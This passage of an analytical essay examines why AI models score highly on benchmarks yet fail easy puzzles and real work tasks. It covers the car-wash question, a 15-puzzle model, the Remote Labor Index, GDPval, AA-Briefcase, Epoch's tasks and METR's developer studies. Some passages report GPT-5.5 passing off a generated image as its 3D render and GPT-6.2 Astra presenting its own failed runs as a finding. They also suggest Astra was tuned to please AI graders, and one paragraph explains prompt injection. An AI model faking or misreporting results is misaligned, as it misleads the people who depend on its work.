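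The pattern is hard to attribute to random error, because most models gave the same answer to a given scenario on most attempts and their mistakes depended on the wording of the question. It fits Sutskever's claim about generalization better, since a person who understands why the car must be at the car wash also understands why it needn't be there for a gift card. Uneven training could also have contributed, because a model that had practised on many trick questions might learn to choose the less obvious answer and so become too cautious. Li and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't say whether that happened.

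### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest boards

Nobody outside the laboratories knows what the car-wash models saw in training. Bhatia (2026) avoids this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved each with a standard algorithm, and wrote the starting board and the moves as a sequence of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, so after the starting board it was predicting the next move.

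The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the algorithm's moves. It can't have done this by memorizing boards, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so asking again would almost always produce the same mistake.

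The model fails because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. People find boards this close to the solution easiest, but the model had practically never started from one. Repeating a test of random boards would not have exposed the weakness, because the model is accurate and consistent on those boards.

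This is a clear case of a failure caused by training coverage, since the training data had no boards that started nearly solved. But every solution in that data passes through a position one move from the end, and the model regularly made that last move correctly after a long series of others. It could not do so when the position came at the start. A person who can finish a long solution can also make its last move alone. The model had learned more narrowly, which is why the missing boards mattered so much.

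Bhatia's model is far smaller than a commercial one and was trained only on the puzzle. Pretraining data for commercial models includes many easy questions, so a gap this complete should be much rarer in commercial models.

### Whether known failures persist

Developers may patch a publicized failure by training a model on the exact question, as Karpathy believes they did for the question about the letters in "strawberry". Testing the model on new questions with the same structure shows whether the underlying ability has also improved.

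The five models that passed all ten of Opper's repeat runs can't have been patched to answer the question, because Opper published its results four days after the original post, too soon for a developer to train and release a model on it. According to daily.dev, the five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, so it's hard to argue that it passed where GPT-5.2 failed because it reasons better. A general preference for driving could explain its success, as with GPT-OSS-120B.

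Later answers to the original wording are less informative. In Opper's undated *AI Roundtable Poll*, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in another Opper poll, but that was a single vote, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, also answered correctly in an Opper poll, but its response referred to "the AI car wash test" and its usual explanation. It had found the answer, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar errand.

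New variants are a better test than Opper's question alone. Before creating CORE-100, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of everyday questions with free-form answers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered Opper's question correctly ten out of ten times, but was right on 80.6% of the broader questions whose hidden requirement was that some object be at the destination. Across all 14 models, accuracy on these questions averaged 61.5%, compared with more than 80% for every other kind of hidden requirement. Accuracy was also higher when the misleading cue was weaker. On 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, it rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

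The problem persisted in the model versions available in July 2026, which the researchers used for CORE-100. The ten models chose the right action 73% of the time when an object had to be present, but at least 92% of the time for other requirements. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving in only 46% of attempts on average. Claude Opus 4.6 missed no requirements in this test. It may have done better than on the free-form questions because the scenarios were different, or because it had two options to choose between.

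The newest models have clearly improved at simple questions of other kinds. The leading models of November answered 96% to 98% of the First Exam's prompts correctly, although each seed had been missed by at least one of the five calibration models a few months earlier. Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds themselves and kept 432 of the 544 prompts private, so the improvement is unlikely to come from patches for famous questions. Its size is less certain, because a seed that one weak model missed once may never have been difficult for the others.

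Vision has also improved. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* cites OpenAI's own test of image understanding, on which GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% and GPT-6 scored 47.4%. But the reviewer found the two versions about equally useful for identifying where holiday photographs were taken. Both recognized a Portuguese town from its paving, and both placed a rock arch in Biarritz, France, in Portugal. The largest group of errors on the First Exam involved positions and paths in images, which resembles the problem with crossing lines that Toner described in models from 2024. The newest models fail such tasks much less often, but the easy questions they do fail are still most likely to be about pictures.

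Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 to collect new questions about everyday tasks that current models still get wrong. If later versions of the exam use these questions, scores could stay below 100% even while models improve, because each new set would be chosen from questions that models had failed. Comparing public and private scores on the current version gives clearer evidence, because a model trained on the 112 public prompts would probably improve much more on those than on the private ones.

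## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

Several organizations have built tests from the kinds of work employers need, such as producing finished spreadsheets, designs and software. In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of the tasks in one of these tests, but on only 4% of the projects in another.

### Tests built from realistic work

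OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February, 74%, after winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%.

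The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork, an online marketplace. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators decide by majority whether the model's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and would be accepted by a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

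The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The index has 240 projects, which puts the margin of error on the top score at about six points, so Fable's lead is too large to be explained by chance.

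Some of the earlier rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The time limit was still 24 hours in November, so extra time doesn't explain the jump from 15.8% to 41.3%.

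As with SWE-bench Pro, it is unclear how much of the rapid rise came from practice on similar tasks and how much from general progress. Contamination is a less likely cause, because 230 of the 240 projects are private.

AA-Briefcase simulates longer office projects. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, which experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months developing. To write a board presentation, a model may have to search hundreds of emails, Slack messages, transcripts and data exports, some of which contradict each other. Artificial Analysis checks the result against a list of requirements, some of which appear only in the files. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on these checks but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

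| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, about 7 hours each | Experts prefer the model's work to a professional's or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | The work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it | 4% (February 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |
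| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks within four long projects | The work meets every requirement on a list | 3% (June 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The 3% score on AA-Briefcase is low largely because the work must meet every requirement. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 12% of the time. GDPval's comparisons are easier to do well in because a strong analysis can make up for a missing detail, and the professional's version may have faults too. Professionals might also miss some of AA-Briefcase's requirements. Without their scores on the same requirements, we can't tell how far 3% falls short of ordinary human work.

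Scoring rules explain much less of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since both compare the model's work with a professional's. The main difference is in the tasks. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the index is mostly visual and audio projects. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the index partly to models' weakness with images and sound and partly to the length of the projects. The Center for AI Safety later found that success did not fall as human completion time rose, which casts doubt on length as a cause. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder for models, so they describe performance on this work poorly.

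Newer GDPval figures are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These are Elo ratings, which come from comparing one model's work with another's. A 100-point lead means judges should prefer the leader's work about 64% of the time, but both models could still be better than professionals, or both worse. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Briefcase v1.1* also ranks models by Elo, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's leading score of 1813 in early November doesn't show whether the 3% has risen.

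OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its own successor to GDPval (reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). Outsiders can't check the result because the test is internal.

Human evaluation is expensive, and AI judges are not yet a good replacement. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both deliverables and inspects them as a client would. It tuned the judge to match the 3.3% of projects that people had accepted from four earlier models, then tested it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

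In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a render of its 3D model, which was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this. Karpathy imagined AI judges for work that programs can't grade, and such a judge might not open the file. If a laboratory used one that didn't, training would reward the model for faking its results.

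Scale Labs reports that the human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. If the figure dates from the launch of the index, when the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, it is weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on borderline work.

All three tests also leave out much of what a job involves. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, so a model that could do 41.3% of its projects could not necessarily do 41.3% of remote work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks instead cover fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and law, and omit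 government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on these tasks but did badly at software engineering, so an overall ranking can hide a weakness in one field.

### Work that is mostly right

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the work by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

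One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra gave those models such small token budgets that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then wrongly presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models given these tasks did better on clearly defined ones, such as data analysis, than on those that required judgment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. This is good evidence that a leading average score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, although it comes from a single small organization. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the original set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly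 automates that step. The remaining tasks therefore understate what models can already take over.

Whether work that is often wrong saves time depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking a model's attempt takes c hours, and the person redoes the whole task if the attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, delegating takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average. This is less than T only if

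p > c / T

Delegating an eight-hour task that takes one hour to check saves time if the model succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. If checking takes six hours, the threshold rises to 75%. It is lower for users who can repair a bad attempt instead of starting again, but users who overlook mistakes may suffer harm beyond lost time. The same success rate can therefore be very useful in programming, where tests catch many faults immediately, and nearly worthless in work that only an expert can check, and only slowly.

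Reports from users are less systematic, but they describe similar problems. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, argues in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's jaggedness no longer consists of simple errors. He had it recreate a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, which he thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the next was childish, and the model did not detect either problem. It also wrote an economics paper that grew to 182 pages because it responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper, and nobody has fully checked its results.

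The commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that most feedback on it has been negative. He thinks it is very good at producing output that an AI grader would score highly. That would fit Sutskever's explanation, but Zvi infers this from the model's behaviour, not from records of its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models nice to work with.

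OpenAI's figures for Astra also suggest that it is inconsistent at office work. On AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 91%, if it was equally likely to get every question right.

### Studies of software developers

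Software offers the best evidence on real work, because developers adopted AI early and their projects have detailed records. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been about 20% faster.

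That result concerns old models and people who had little to gain from help because they knew their code so well. The error in their own estimates is more likely to still apply, and it is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published its results in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger and began redesigning the experiment.

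More recently, METR estimated that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimate covers a whole company with early access to its own best models, so it isn't directly comparable with the trials. Still, the 19% slowdown no longer fairly describes how AI affects skilled developers.

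METR studied whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge them into the project. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had once accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

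The maintainers' objections included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. Some of these faults would be easy to fix after a reviewer's comment, but the models had no chance to respond. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the tests measure too little than that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It covers only models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0 grade models on whether a maintainer would merge their changes, so they should overstate usefulness less.

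Even good code doesn't help anyone until someone releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A bottleneck could produce this difference even if the AI-written code were excellent. Suppose coding accounts for 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so a team can make 30% more releases. But more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, because some of the extra activity may consist of code that nobody needed or that developers later had to correct. The flat downloads could also mean that developers released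 more software than users wanted.

### Which obstacles belong to the model and which to the workplace

In a 2025 talk, Helen Toner gave four reasons to expect AI to remain uneven: some results are hard to verify, some context is hard to supply, some settings are adversarial, and some work has physical or social demands. Each difficulty can come from the model, the workplace, or both, and only the part that comes from the model is relevant to Sutskever's claim about generalization.

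Work that is hard to verify is difficult to train models on and difficult to trust them with. An employer who won't know for years whether a business strategy works has little basis for relying on one that a model wrote, however good it is. Better learning would solve the training problem, but employers would still struggle to judge the work.

Missing context is mostly a problem with the workplace. No learning method would tell a model which of Georgetown University's guidance documents are out of date if only a few administrators know. New employees don't know either, but they can ask around and remember the answers.

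However, models also fail often on tests that supply the context, which suggests that missing context is only part of the problem. Brand and Burnham say that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model all the information it needs, but even Fable 5.2 failed 58.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger models did worse when they had to search for information, passing about 40% of the checks that required five or more files, but they passed only about 55% of those that required just the prompt. These failures come from the model or its harness rather than from the workplace.

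Adversaries can be a problem wherever strangers can reach an AI system. Toner contrasts a scientist using a model that nobody is trying to mislead with a military user or a business on the open web. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Some workplaces expose an agent to more of these attacks than others, but its ability to resist them depends on what it has learned. A model that had learned to tell whose instructions to follow would be harder to fool with an unfamiliar trick.

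Physical and social demands also divide in this way. An event planner can do much of the job online but benefits from walking through the venue and knowing the suppliers. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, then builds others when the first ones don't quite work. She doubts that a model without decades of such tinkering could advise him over video as well as an older colleague did. An employer would have to provide a body and long-standing relationships, but a model might learn a feel for faulty equipment from records of other experiments, if it generalized well enough.

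Toner's examples also include failures that none of these obstacles explains. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and the model said only that it would consider the offer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Both mistakes were easy to verify, and avoiding them required no private knowledge. An early agent made them, and models have improved since, but Sutskever's explanation is about this kind of failure.

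Toner expects uneven AI to be disruptive, and she does not conclude that change will be slow. She expects organizations that redesign their work around such AI to gain an advantage over those that wait for a model that can simply replace an employee.

### Whether economic impact is still far behind

Sutskever told Patel that the economic impact of models seemed "dramatically behind" their eval scores. Testing that claim would require knowing how much impact the scores should have had, and nobody has a formula for converting a benchmark score into output or profit. AI companies' revenue has also grown very quickly in the year since he made the remark.

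OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and was nearing $70 billion by September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). None of these figures is audited, and each projects recent sales over a full year. If accurate, the latest figures add up to about $135 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of the size of the US economy, although many of the companies' customers are elsewhere. That is small for a technology with expert scores in many fields, but OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly.

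Revenue measures what customers will pay, which is different from how often the product works. A subscriber pays the same whether the answers are right or wrong, and a company that pays by the token also pays for failed attempts. If a customer retries a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance p of success, the average number of attempts is 1/p. At the same price per attempt, a model that succeeds half the time would then bring in almost twice as much revenue per finished task as one that succeeds 95% of the time. Customers would eventually move to a better model, so revenue is some evidence of usefulness. But it may come mostly from uses such as programming, where mistakes are easy to catch.

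Adoption figures are more modest. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to a US Census question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That survey relies on managers' own estimates, and effects could have grown at companies that already had one without changing the share.

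OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the study suggests that AI can change what clients buy without simply removing the work. That makes AI's total effect harder to see in employment or spending.

Sutskever's premise therefore still has some support, but his is only one of several possible explanations. A company that bought a model with human-like learning would still have to give it access to files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and find people to review its work. Epoch's managers already had a review process and staff who knew what they wanted, yet they would still have sent every piece back.
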